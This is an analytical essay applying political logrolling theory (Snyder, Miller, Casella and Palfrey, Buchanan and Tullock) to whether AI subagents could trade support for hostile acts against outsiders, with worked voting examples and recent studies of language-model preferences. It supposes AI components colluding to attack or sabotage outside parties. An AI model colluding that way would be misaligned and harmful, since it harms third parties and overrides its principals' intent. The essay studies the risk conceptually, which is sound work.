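# Conditions under which AI subagents could trade support for external aggression

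## What trading support means, and why it has been blamed for wars of expansion

Logrolling is an exchange of support across issues, in which one party backs a measure it dislikes in return for support on a measure it cares about more. The word comes from American politics, and most research on it concerns legislatures. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder used it to explain why industrial great powers have so often expanded until other states combined against them. He argued that economic groups and state bureaucracies each wanted a limited programme and traded support to get it, and that together they produced a foreign policy more hostile than any of them had asked for.

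Many AI systems also consist of several parts, such as a team of language models that divide up a job. If these parts had objectives of their own, they might trade support in the same way, and some of that support could be for an attack on somebody outside the system. Nobody has reported a case of this. Political scientists have studied the human mechanism for decades, but there is much less research on whether AI systems could meet its requirements.

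### Three kinds of exchange

Settlers on the American frontier had to clear logs too heavy for one family to move, so neighbours took turns helping each other, a practice called logrolling. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (1999) recounts in his encyclopedia entry *Logrolling* that by 1809 commentators were using the word for political deals they considered immoral. Miller remarks that this bad reputation might seem puzzling, given how much theory and evidence supports voluntary trade. He works through three cases, and the important question in each is who else the deal affects.

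The first is ordinary barter. A grows only apples, B grows only oranges, and both want a mixed diet, so they swap some fruit. Nobody else is worse off. Even this trade is harder if the apples ripen first, because A has to hand over apples now for oranges later, and B needs a way to make a believable promise.

In the next case, official A has sole control of issue X and official B has sole control of issue Y. Without a deal, each picks the option he prefers on his own issue. But if each cares more about the other's issue, they can agree to decide against their own preferences on the issues they control, so that each gets his way on the issue that matters more to him. This works like the trade of apples for oranges, except that officials' decisions usually affect other people. The deal is sure to raise welfare only if it affects nobody else, or if the two officials perfectly represent everybody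 it does affect, which Miller thinks is unlikely in politics. The other people affected cannot overturn the deal, because they control neither issue.

In the third case, A and B are legislators with one vote each on both issues. Each is in the minority on the issue she cares about more, and each could tip the other's minority into a majority, so they trade votes. Here the outsiders also have votes, so they can cancel the trade with one of their own, a "counter-logroll". If A and B together make up a majority, the outsiders can't do this, but an excluded member can still propose to strike out one or two of the coalition's projects, and everyone except the beneficiaries of those projects would gain if the proposal passed. Miller concludes that such deals are inherently unstable.

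A foreign country targeted by a logroll is in roughly the same position as the bystanders in the second case. The deal harms it and it has no vote, though unlike the bystanders, it may be able to retaliate.

The members of a trading coalition can also lose. Suppose the coalition grows one member at a time. Each member wants his own project included, but every added project raises the costs they all share, so each member's net gain shrinks and may turn negative. Everyone would then have been better off without the trading, even though joining made sense at every step. Miller traces this argument to E. E. Schattschneider, who made it in 1935 about the Smoot-Hawley Tariff, the American tariff act of 1930.

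### How limited programmes add up to overexpansion

Snyder's theory is much the same, with foreign enemies in place of tariff costs. It starts from groups that would each gain from one particular kind of expansion or military preparation. Admirals and shipbuilders would gain from a fleet, for example, and a colonial lobby from a colony. Only a few people gain, while the whole population bears burdens such as taxes, casualties and the hostility of other states. The ordinary taxpayer loses too little from any one programme to organise against it.

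Usually no group can run the state alone, so the groups form a coalition. The easiest way to hold it together is to let every member have its programme, because members told to cut back might leave. Each programme alienates some foreign power, so together they alienate several at once, which no member wanted.

How far trading support leads to expansion depends on how concentrated power is. Robert Kelly, a scholar of international relations, sets out this argument in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)* (Duck of Minerva, 2012). Britain and the United States industrialised early and gradually, which left them with many competing interests and politics closer to what the public wanted. The Soviet Union industrialised very late, under a leadership strong enough to discipline its factions. Germany and Japan fell in between. Their politics were open enough for interest groups to bargain, but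 there were so few important groups that heavy industry and the military could dominate.

These groups also benefit from controlling information. A parliament that wants to know whether an offensive would succeed has little choice but to ask the general staff, which may itself want the offensive.

The coalition still has to persuade the people who will pay for expansion. It uses what Snyder calls myths of empire, arguments that the state can be safe only if it expands. One myth is that gains and losses accumulate, so that losing one outpost leads to losing the next. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, a remote spot on the Upper Nile, because of a theory that a few French explorers there might dam the river and start a chain of disasters ending in the collapse of the British economy. Other myths are that attack is easier than defence, or that threats make other states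 give way. Statesmen use the same arguments to make the groups' separate programmes look like one policy. After enough repetition people believe the arguments, often including those who made them up, and by then it is hard for anyone to reverse the policy. In several of Snyder's cases, the elites who had promoted expansion lost power sooner because of it.

Snyder tested the theory on five countries: Germany in the early twentieth century, Japan between the world wars, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union after 1945 and the United States during the Cold War. Germany is the clearest example of the trade. According to a passage from his book reproduced in the blog post *Quote of the day* (2013), the Junkers, Prussia's landowning aristocracy, got grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia; the navy and heavy industry got a fleet, which antagonised Britain; and the army got an offensive war plan,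 which set nearly all the rest of Europe against Germany. Landowners had little use for battleships and manufacturers gained nothing from more expensive bread, but each group could accept the other's policy in order to get its own.

Realists explain the same history by the pressures that states put on one another, and would say that expansion can be the safer course when standing still is dangerous. Snyder objects that aggressive states tend to provoke alliances against themselves, as realists should expect, so outside pressure alone cannot explain why some of them kept going. Cognitive explanations blame misperception by leaders, who draw a lesson from an early success and keep applying it after it has stopped working. Snyder answers that leaders largely choose the lessons that suit them. To explain why some states stopped, he looks to domestic politics. In *Imperial Temptations* (2003)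 he cites two democracies, Britain and the United States. Britain settled its quarrels with France and Russia around 1900 to concentrate on Germany, and the United States pulled back after Vietnam.

The most serious criticism concerns Germany, the case that fits the theory best. Keir Lieber, in *The New History of World War I* (2007), argued from newly available evidence that German leaders deliberately provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. On this view, they had no bold plan for a quick victory and did not lose control of events. John Mearsheimer, a realist, had earlier called the decision a calculated risk, as a commenter on *Quote of the day* points out. If they are right, the leadership wanted the war of 1914, so logrolling is not needed to explain it as an overall result that nobody wanted.

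Snyder replied to Lieber the following year, in the exchange *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). His earlier writing already allows for a deliberate war. In *Imperial Temptations*, the Germans choose to fight Russia soon because they expect the Russian army to grow stronger, and the choice backfires by bringing in other powers. Lieber's evidence bears mostly on why Germany's leaders decided to fight in 1914. The tariffs and the fleet bear on the earlier question of why Germany had so many enemies by then, and the logrolling account seems to hold up better there. Kelly notes on Duck of Minerva that the theory has only one non-Western case, Japan, and that Snyder admits it does not cover empires before industrialisation.

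This dispute is a warning for anyone looking for the same mechanism in an AI system. A group's aggressive act does not show that its members traded support for it, because one member may have wanted the act and been in charge.

### What a part must do before it counts as trading

A composite agent, such as Imperial Germany, is a system that acts as one towards the outside world but whose actions come from several interacting parts. A subagent is a part of such a system that can usefully be described as having its own objective. External aggression is a costly hostile act by the composite agent against an outside party, such as an attack, a threat or a seizure of resources. For example, a team of AI agents running an online shop would commit external aggression if it sabotaged a competitor's servers.

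The word "usefully" makes the requirement easy to meet. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on whose goals AI systems should serve, counts anything that interacts with its environment as an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, including organisations and governments. It adds that one can predict an agent's actions from its goals or infer its goals from its actions.

*Spacetimes with Semantics (II), Scaling of agency, semantics, and tenancy* (2015) allows an observer to draw a boundary around any collection of agents and treat it as one larger agent. The paper distinguishes interior promises, which the agents inside make to each other, from exterior promises, which they make to agents outside. In those terms, a logroll is a set of interior promises, some of which may require harming someone outside the boundary.

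None of this guarantees that the parts agree. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that an agent made of parts may have adversaries inside it as well as outside. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, go further and define subagents mathematically. Each subagent *i* has a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes and a welfare function Wᵢ that scores them. The composite's distribution P is a weighted geometric average of the members' distributions:

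P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β add up to one, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities also add up to one. A subagent gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher under P than under its own Pᵢ.

Lee and colleagues then set Wᵢ equal to log Pᵢ, because training rewards a language model for giving high log-probability to the text it sees. They prove that with only two possible outcomes, two subagents with different distributions can never combine so that one gains without the other losing, because the average lands between them and pulls at least one away from what it favours. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose two subagents both put 90% on the same favourite, but one gives the other two outcomes 8% and 2%, while the second gives them 2% and 8%. An equal-weight pool puts about 91.8% on the favourite and 4.1% on each of the others,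 which raises each subagent's expected score from about −0.375 to −0.360.

This proof is about a model of pooling, which is different from trade. In the example, the gain comes from a favourite that the two subagents share, whereas a logroll depends on their wanting different things. The subagents also don't give anything up in return for something else, and they have no way to refuse.

A part literally trades support only if its support depends on what it gets in return. The part needs an objective that predicts its behaviour across a range of situations and differs from the objective of the whole. It also has to be able to withhold something. Finally, it must back a measure it would otherwise oppose, and do so because its own measure gets backing in return. If an experimenter removed that backing, the part's support would end too. A car's brakes work against its engine, and one could ascribe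 a goal to each, but they don't trade because the brakes never release in exchange for anything.

However, the parts of an AI system need not bargain with each other to trade support. Miller thinks most logrolling is implicit, meaning that a political entrepreneur puts together a programme that enough factions will support, and the factions may never negotiate with each other. One part of an AI system could do the same for the others. This would count as an exchange only if each part supported the programme because it included something that part wanted.

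For subagents to trade support for external aggression in this sense, four conditions have to hold:

1. The parties want different things, and each cares more about the issue on which it needs help than about the one on which it gives way.
2. The decision rule gives each party a vote, a veto or some other contribution that the others need and that it can hold back.
3. Each party can count on the others to keep their side of the bargain, even when one side falls due later.
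4. Enough of the cost of the aggression falls on people or systems with no say in the decision that the parties still expect to gain from the exchange.

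## A worked exchange, and why the parties must want different things

Suppose a composite agent has three subagents, A, B and C, and acts only if at least two of them vote for the action. Each wants to run one hostile campaign against an outsider. A campaign is worth 5 to its sponsor and nothing to the other two. It also provokes retaliation that does 6 units of harm, split equally among the three. A's campaign would therefore leave A better off by 3 and B and C worse off by 2 each, so B and C vote against it and it fails by two votes to one. B's and C's campaigns fail in the same way.

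A and B can get round this by voting for each other's campaigns. Each gains 3 from its own campaign and loses 2 from the other's, for a net gain of 1. C suffers its share of the retaliation for both campaigns, gains nothing, and loses 4.

| Campaigns that pass | A | B | C | Members together | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's only | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −10 |
| A's and B's | +1 | +1 | −4 | −2 | −20 |
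| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −30 |

The victim of each campaign also loses 10, but no subagent counts this loss when it votes. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a survey of the theory, uses the same values of +3 and −2 for three voters with ordinary proposals.

The three would never agree to run all the campaigns as one package, because each would lose 1, but they can still end up running them all through separate deals. Suppose each campaign has two stages, and each stage is worth 1.5 to its sponsor and −1 to each of the others. A and B trade support for one stage each, then A and C do the same, then B and C. Each subagent gains 0.5 from each of its two deals and loses 2 from the deal between the other two, for a net loss of 1. Casella and Macé work through a famous example of this kind that William Riker and Steven Brams published in 1973. It has three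 voters, six proposals and three trades. In each trade, the two traders gain 2 apiece and the third voter loses 6, so everyone starts with 2 and ends with 0.

In that situation all three voters would gain by agreeing together to cancel every trade. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey 2018) proves that if any group of voters can trade, including all of them at once, some sequence of trades always reaches a point where trading stops. Trading stops only at an outcome that nobody can improve on without making some voter worse off. Such an outcome can still harm a voter. The deal between A and B already meets the standard, because nobody can repair C's loss without taking something from A or B.

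Casella and Palfrey treat votes as ballots that voters exchange. Once A holds B's ballot on A's campaign, and B holds A's ballot on B's, C has nothing to offer either of them. If A and B have only made promises, C can offer to vote for A's campaign if A votes against B's. A would then get 3 instead of 1, and C would lose 2 instead of 4. But B and C would both prefer to stop A's campaign too. That would leave no campaigns, and A and B would again have a reason to trade. Every possible outcome loses a majority vote to some other outcome, so the deal between A and B lasts only if something forces them to keep their promises.

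### Separability and intensity

The example is a small case of a general model in which an odd number N of voters decide K yes-or-no proposals one at a time. If proposal k passes, voter i gets a value of z(i,k), which is positive if the voter favours the proposal and negative if the voter opposes it. A proposal that fails is worth 0. Voter i's total is the sum of z(i,k) over the proposals that pass.

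Adding up the values this way assumes that the voters have separable objectives, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue does not depend on how the others are settled. A's campaign is worth −2 to B whether or not C's goes ahead, and the deal with A changes how B votes but not what it wants.

Intensity is the size of z(i,k) without its sign. A has an intensity of 3 on its own campaign and 2 on B's, and this difference makes the trade worthwhile. Both numbers describe A's own concerns, so nobody has to decide whether A's 3 is bigger than B's 2 in any absolute sense. Casella and Palfrey note that their results depend only on how each voter ranks the possible outcomes, of which there are eight here. A would make the same trades if all its values were multiplied by a hundred. The table's column for the members together, however, assumes a common unit. A firm's departments might use money,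 but a set of AI subagents may have no such unit.

In a laboratory experiment by Casella and Palfrey, described in Casella and Macé's survey, participants traded votes roughly as theory predicts. On average, they gained and gave up votes on the proposals where theory predicted they would. However, many of their trades involved votes that could not change any result.

Now suppose that m members each sponsor a campaign and support one another's. Each sponsor gains g from its own campaign and loses l from each of the others, so it comes out ahead if

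g > (m − 1) × l

Casella and Macé give this condition for the case in which every voter has a proposal in the package. In the example, g is 3 and l is 2, so a package of two proposals works (3 > 2) and a package of three does not (3 < 4).

One more step shows how a group can approve something that is bad for it. Let G be what a campaign is worth to its sponsor before retaliation, and R the cost of the retaliation, shared among all N members. Then g = G − R/N and l = R/N, and the condition becomes

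G > (m/N) × R

Members with no campaign in the package vote against it, so m has to be a majority. With three members, two sponsors are enough, and G must exceed two thirds of R, which is 4. With 101 members, 51 sponsors are enough, and G only has to exceed about half of R. But the members as a whole gain from a campaign only if G is greater than R. If G is between about half of R and R, a large group loses from the campaign, even though a bare majority of its members can gain by trading support.

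### Campaigns that affect each other

Real campaigns are seldom separable. A second one may cost more because the first has already made an enemy, or because the two victims join forces. The usual way to extend the model, which *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes for complex negotiations, is to add a term for each pair of issues that interact. If the second campaign costs s more than the first, A's total becomes

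3a − 2b − (s/3)ab

where a and b are 1 if the campaign in question passes and 0 if it fails. With both campaigns under way A gets 1 − s/3, so the deal is worth making only if s is below 3. In other words, the second round of retaliation has to cost less than 9.

This is a difficulty for the logrolling account of Imperial Germany, because Germany's separate enemies combined. The extra loss was presumably large, and groups that foresaw it would have had less reason to trade. But they may not have foreseen it. If s is 6 and A and B evaluate each campaign as though it were the only one, they each expect to gain 1 but lose 1, while C loses 6. The myths of empire that Snyder describes could keep a coalition from noticing such a loss.

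Learning the value of s halfway through may not help either. Suppose A's campaign has gone ahead, and B has lost 2 from it, when both learn that s is 6. B's own campaign would now lose it 4 through retaliation but gain it 5. B therefore does better to insist on its half of the bargain, although both would have been better off with no bargain.

Combining campaigns can also reduce the total loss, for example if they share a victim that can retaliate only so much. Suppose the members together lose 6 from the first campaign and 3 from each of the next two. Their total loss is then 12, or 4 per member, and each member nets 1. C now joins, and the package passes unanimously because no member is worse off.

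### The case for letting intense minorities trade

The deal so far looks like a way of cheating majority rule. The best-known defence of such trades is in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962). They object that in a simple majority vote, somebody passionately opposed to a measure counts for no more than somebody mildly in favour. If the first could offer the second something in return for their vote, both would be happier. Their example is a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. They argue that it might well pass in a national referendum but would have no chance in Congress, because the minority's supporters would promise votes on other bills to defeat it. Trading changes the result only when the minority cares more than the majority, since otherwise the majority can match any offer.

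Their main example is a township of a hundred farmers who pay jointly for repairs to local roads. Only four or five of them depend on any one road. If the farmers vote selfishly on each repair separately, they reject them all and the roads fall apart, but if they trade votes, the roads get mended. Trading votes also helps A, B and C if each campaign is worth 7 to its sponsor instead of 5. The sponsor then gains 5 and the other two lose 4 between them. A majority would still reject each campaign in a separate vote, although running all three would leave every member 1 better off.

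The argument fails at 5. A and B will trade as long as each cares more about its own campaign than about the other's. For the group to benefit, A's gain from its campaign would also have to exceed B and C's combined loss from it, but the gain is 3 and the loss is 4.

Buchanan and Tullock see the difficulty. In his own bargains, each farmer weighs only the tax he will pay and treats the taxes of the 49 farmers outside the bargain as free money. But he also has to help pay for the bargains other farmers strike without him, so the township spends more on every road than the people who live along it would think sensible. The economists doubt that foresight would make farmers hold back, because whoever moves first gains for a while and restraint would take complete mutual trust. They mostly blame majority rule, since it lets 51 people ignore the other 49. In the formula above, a stricter rule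 means a larger m, and if everyone has a veto the condition becomes G > R.

Later theoretical work is less optimistic about vote trading. Casella and Macé conclude that the gains from it depend on strong and restrictive assumptions. Mending a road also does no harm to people in the next township, whereas a campaign worth 7 to its sponsor may satisfy every member of the group and still do 10 worth of harm to its victim.

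### Objectives that leave nothing to trade

The subagents must differ in their objectives as well as in the intensity of their preferences. Suppose all three had the same objective, so that they shared the gains from each campaign as well as the costs. A campaign worth 5 would then bring each subagent 5/3 and cost it 2. All three would oppose every campaign, and a deal between A and B would only pass two measures that both disliked. If each campaign were worth 9, each subagent would gain 3 and lose 2, and all three would vote for every campaign without a deal. Casella and Palfrey leave unanimous issues out of their model because exchanging votes on them can never change the result.

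So a group with one shared objective can be very aggressive without any logrolling, which is close to Lieber's picture of Germany in 1914.

Disagreement over a single issue is no better for trade. If A's campaign is the only item on the agenda, A has no vote that B needs. A might offer B 2.5 units of computing budget, leaving both 0.5 better off, but that is a side payment, which requires something they both value and can transfer. If B stood to lose 3, as much as A stood to gain, no payment could leave both better off.

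Adding a second issue may give parties something to trade, even if they disagree about both. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) illustrates a model learning to logroll with a round of *Deal or No Deal*, a bargaining game that researchers use with language models. Two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The trained agent values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at nothing. Its partner values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. If the agent takes the books and the partner takes the hat, each gets items it values at 6. The balls offer no such trade, because both agents value them equally and one can gain only what the other loses.

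A and B can want different things and still gain nothing by trading support. If each valued its own campaign at +2 and the other's at −2, the swap would bring each of them zero.

Researchers who want to study trading build these differences in. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) has two language models play a hiring manager and a job candidate, each with a private table of points for salary, holiday, start date and other issues. Each model's score is the sum of its points on each issue. On some issues the two want the same thing, on others they want opposite things, and on others they can trade. Experiments like these can show that language models can logroll when given suitable objectives, but not whether the parts of a working AI system have such objectives.

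### Finding out whether an AI component has an objective of its own

An experimenter could use the numbers for A, B and C to test whether B has an objective that somebody could trade with. Asked to vote on each campaign alone and on the two as a pair, B should reject A's campaign alone but accept its own campaign and the pair. If A withdraws its backing for B's campaign, B should go back to opposing A's. With A's backing restored, the experimenter could raise the losses from retaliation. B should accept the pair until each campaign causes a loss of 7.5, because B's share of the two losses is then 5, which cancels its gain. If B's answers stay the same when the whole test is repeated with a different cover story and a different job title for B, it has such an objective.

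Even good results would not fully settle the matter. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour can in principle reveal an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and designs the environments, and if the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly. No language model behaves that way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale that runs from systems with no goal, through those that keep a goal within a single context, to those whose policies hold across contexts. A trade completed inside one conversation might need only a goal that lasts for that context, but giving support in one setting in return for a favour in another requires policies that hold across contexts.

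A job title is poor evidence of what an agent wants. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had language models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in games about environmental policy. In twelve scenarios the pay-offs favoured polluting. When the models had descriptions of their characters, they almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see the full pay-off table. Without the descriptions, two Qwen models reached it 65 to 90 per cent of the time when they could see the table, but the Llama and Mistral models still did not, and all the models were small. The result counts against relying on pay-off tables as well as titles, since writing "+3" beside an agent's campaign does not by itself make the agent want it.

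Personality descriptions also carry over poorly from one setting to another. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, an IT fault and a jewel theft. For each of the three ways agents could gather information, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the assigned personality did. A classifier trained to recognise ten personalities in one story identified the right one in another story 10.4 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Descriptions that named a concrete action, such as preferring conversation, carried over better.

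An observer can infer even less about a component's objectives from its specialism. A component that checks software for security holes may be very good at it and still not want a bigger security budget. The German general staff knew about offensives, but it had a reason to trade only because it also wanted one.

Better evidence comes from choices that predict other choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games about shared resources and estimated how much weight each put on its own pay-off, other players' pay-offs, inequality and the environment. They estimated planning faults at the same time, so that short-sightedness would not be mistaken for selfishness. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Standard questionnaire-style tests of the same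 preferences did not do so consistently, which is a reason to watch how a component bargains instead of asking what it cares about.

The intensities of models' preferences seem less stable than their rankings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The categories stayed in broadly the same order across these formats, but the rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A cares about its own campaign and B's in a ratio of 3 to 2, so a shift of that size in the wrong direction would make A care more about B's campaign than its own, and there would be no deal. Only a large difference in intensity would survive a change of setting. The list of options can matter too. The models in *The Innate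 Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) largely satisfied the axioms of utility theory, but did worst on the axiom that adding an irrelevant option should not change a choice.

A preference also has to affect behaviour before it can be used to trade for support. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted the choices of seven models well enough to predict 94 per cent of new ones. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay or translation won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to try hard won 77 per cent of comparisons, so they were able to do better. This result counts against trades in which one part offers another effort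 in return for support. It is less relevant to votes, because a vote is itself a choice between outcomes, and the models made those choices very consistently.

AI models' preferences seem to be growing more coherent. In late 2025, *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) offered eight models trade-offs involving things like shutdown and reduced computing power, and found meaningfully coherent preferences in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and topic. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had twenty models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The more capable models had stronger preferences and were less often circular in them, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

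In the same experiment, the models largely agreed with one another. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for question types and about 0.5 to 0.6 for professional tasks. Almost all the models would rather explain a concept than recommend a product. Two agents with the same tastes can argue over who gets the pleasant work, as the players argue over the balls, but neither can do the other a favour at little sacrifice to itself.

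## Decision rules that give a subagent something to sell

Even a subagent that wants different things from its partners can trade with them only if they need its consent. Among voters, this depends on whether a vote is pivotal, meaning that the outcome would change if its holder switched sides. Casella and Macé credit William Riker and Steven Brams with showing that a swap of votes can leave two voters strictly better off only if each gives up a pivotal vote. A swap that changes no outcome helps nobody. If it changed only one outcome, both voters would have to favour that change, and voters who agree on an issue gain nothing by trading votes on it. So a swap that benefits both must change at least two outcomes, one in each voter's favour.

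A's campaign fails by two votes to one, so either B or C could reverse the result by switching. B and C are rival sellers of the deciding vote, because A needs only one of them.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) uses a definition that covers several decision rules at once. Each proposal has its own list of winning coalitions, which are the groups that can pass it, and adding a member to a winning coalition never makes it lose. A supporter is pivotal if the group would drop off the list without it, and an opponent is pivotal if its joining would put the group on the list. For A's and B's campaigns, the lists look like this:

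| Rule | Groups that can launch A's campaign | Groups that can launch B's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A decides everything | Any that includes A | Any that includes A |
| Majority | Any two, or all three | Any two, or all three |
| Unanimity | All three together | All three together |
| Divided jurisdictions, each controlling what the other needs | Any that includes B | Any that includes A |

### A single decider

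If A decides everything, it runs its own campaign, gains 3 and rejects the other two campaigns. Casella and Palfrey note that trading votes cannot change such an outcome, because the decider has nothing to gain from a trade and the others' votes don't affect the result. B could still buy A's approval with a side payment, since B gains more from its campaign than A loses.

B and C may also be able to withhold information or work. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) considers a committee in which only one member's vote counts, and points out that the other members have no incentive to gather information because their votes never affect the result. A decider who depends on them for information therefore has to reward them for it, and one possible reward is approval of a campaign. If A can't attack without a report that only B can write, B can effectively veto the attack by refusing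 to write it. Withholding effort seems to give present models less leverage, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes they preferred.

### Majority vote

Under majority rule, a subagent can withhold its vote or trade it for votes on other issues. Its vote is worth more when the result is close. If a committee of 101 opposes A's campaign by 100 votes to one, no single opponent has anything to sell to A, because the campaign would pass only if a deal won over 50 of them at once. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, likewise expect stronger incentives to trade in legislatures when results are narrower.

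Voters often don't know how close the result will be. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, works out what a trade is worth to voters who know how preferences are distributed in general but not what their partner wants. Take a voter with a stake of u₁ on issue 1 and u₂ on issue 2, who gives up a vote on issue 2 to get one on issue 1. Her expected gain is

2|u₁| × p₁ − 2|u₂| × p₂

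where p₁ is the probability that her partner disagrees with her on issue 1 and has the deciding vote there, and p₂ is the probability that they disagree on issue 2 and she has the deciding vote. The 2s appear because Jones counts a loss on an issue as −u instead of 0. If all the other members are equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the result half the time in a committee of three, about a quarter of the time in a committee of eleven and about 8 per cent of the time in a committee of 101. In a large committee, even a small cost of negotiating could outweigh the gain from a single swap.

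Jones also asks how often such trades help the committee as a whole. Using American survey data on economic inequality and government regulation, he finds that about 38.5 per cent of them would. The share ranges from none to nearly all, depending on the preferences.

C may be able to break up the deal between A and B by offering one of them support for nothing in return. In *Generous legislators?* (Hortala-Vallve, 2011), legislators whom a logroll would harm may use this tactic. If C reliably votes for A's campaign, A no longer needs B's vote and does better to vote against B's campaign, so C suffers retaliation for one campaign instead of two. In the paper's leading example, the generous legislator minds one project more than the other and supports the one it minds less, but C minds both campaigns equally and would have to pick one.

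### When trading stops

To prove that trading can come to an end, Casella and Palfrey give each voter a score. They multiply the number of votes she holds on each issue by her intensity on it, and add up the results. A starts with one vote on each of the three campaigns, for a score of 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. After exchanging ballots with B, it has two votes on its own campaign, none on B's and one on C's, for a score of 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. If trades take place only between pairs, and nobody trades votes that make no difference, each trade eventually has to raise the scores of both traders. Scores can't rise forever, since even holding every vote would give A only 21, so trading stops whatever order the trades come in.

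Vote trading in larger groups can cycle. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, four voters in a committee of seven trade votes to defeat four proposals. Two of them then trade back to revive two of the proposals, and the other two do the same, which returns everyone to the starting point. But trading eventually stops if every profitable trade has some chance of being the next one.

In their laboratory experiment, 85 students sat in committees of five. Everyone could see how much each member cared about each issue, and members offered a vote on one issue for a vote on another until time ran out. By then, no pair had a profitable swap left in 76 per cent of rounds with two issues and 64 per cent of rounds with three. Members shifted fewer votes than predicted, holding an average of 1.43 votes where the theory predicted 2.07 and 0.56 where it predicted none.

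The order of trades fitted less well, as Casella and Palfrey acknowledge in the published version. They suggest that members who made swaps that changed no result may have been insuring against later trades by others, since they were adding votes on issues they cared about. An AI subagent could have the same reason to collect support it doesn't yet need, so an observer who saw a swap couldn't conclude that it had changed the group's decision.

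### Why votes have no ordinary market price

If the subagents had money, they might buy and sell votes instead of swapping them. Casella and Macé explain that an ordinary market would break down because a vote's value, unlike an ordinary good's, depends on who holds the other votes. Suppose Ann and Alex prefer one option, which is worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex, and Bob prefers the other, which is worth 30 to him. Each has one vote, so Bob needs one more to win. At a price above 12, Ann and Alex both want to sell, but Bob buys only one vote. Below 10, neither wants to sell. At a price in between, Alex sells, but then Ann's vote can't change the outcome and she would sell it at any price, so there are again two sellers and one buyer. No price balances supply and demand.

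Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, get around this by letting traders choose at random between buying and selling, so that supply matches demand on average. In their equilibrium, whenever votes are traded, one voter ends up with a majority of them. All but the two voters who care most about the outcome offer to sell. With enough voters, the group does worse on average than under majority rule without a market.

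A market can therefore turn a majority system into one with a single decider, probably the subagent that feels most strongly about the campaign, whether for or against it. If everyone in such a market knows which side is the minority, and the strength of preferences follows the same distribution on both sides, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half as the number of voters grows, however small its share. In a large enough group, a faction of one in ten that wanted an attack would then get it about half the time.

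### Vetoes and side payments

Under unanimity every member has a veto, so C now has something to sell. At the original values, A and B each gain 1 from running their two campaigns and C loses 4. Their combined gain of 2 is too small to compensate C, so C's veto blocks the package. Backing C's campaign as well wouldn't help, because all three would then lose 1.

If each campaign is worth 7 to its sponsor instead of 5, and the retaliation is unchanged, A and B each gain 3 from the two campaigns, or 6 in total. They can transfer 4 of this to C to cover its loss and keep 1 each. The package then passes, and the two victims lose 10 each, as they would have without the veto.

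| Worth of a campaign | Campaigns and payment | A | B | C | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A's and B's, no payment | +1 | +1 | −4 | −20 |
| 7 | A's and B's, no payment | +3 | +3 | −4 | −20 |
| 7 | A's and B's, C receives 4 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −20 |
| 7 | All three, no payment | +1 | +1 | +1 | −30 |

A veto with side payments protects members of the group, but not outsiders. Taking away the subagents' means of payment wouldn't necessarily help outsiders either. If A and B have no money to offer, they can get C's consent by backing C's campaign, which leaves three victims instead of two. The members might prefer this even if they had money, because three campaigns bring them a total of 3 and two bring only 2.

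Lazrak and Zhang (2025) study such payments in general in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*. Members of a committee make each other binding promises of transfers that depend on whether a measure passes, and nobody can withdraw a promise unless the recipient agrees. If the members' gains from the measure add up to more than their losses, some stable set of promises exists and the measure passes, whether the rule requires a simple majority, unanimity or something in between. The sum includes only the members, so it leaves out the victims' loss of 20. For the two campaigns, it comes to −2 when each is worth 5 and +2 when each is worth 7.

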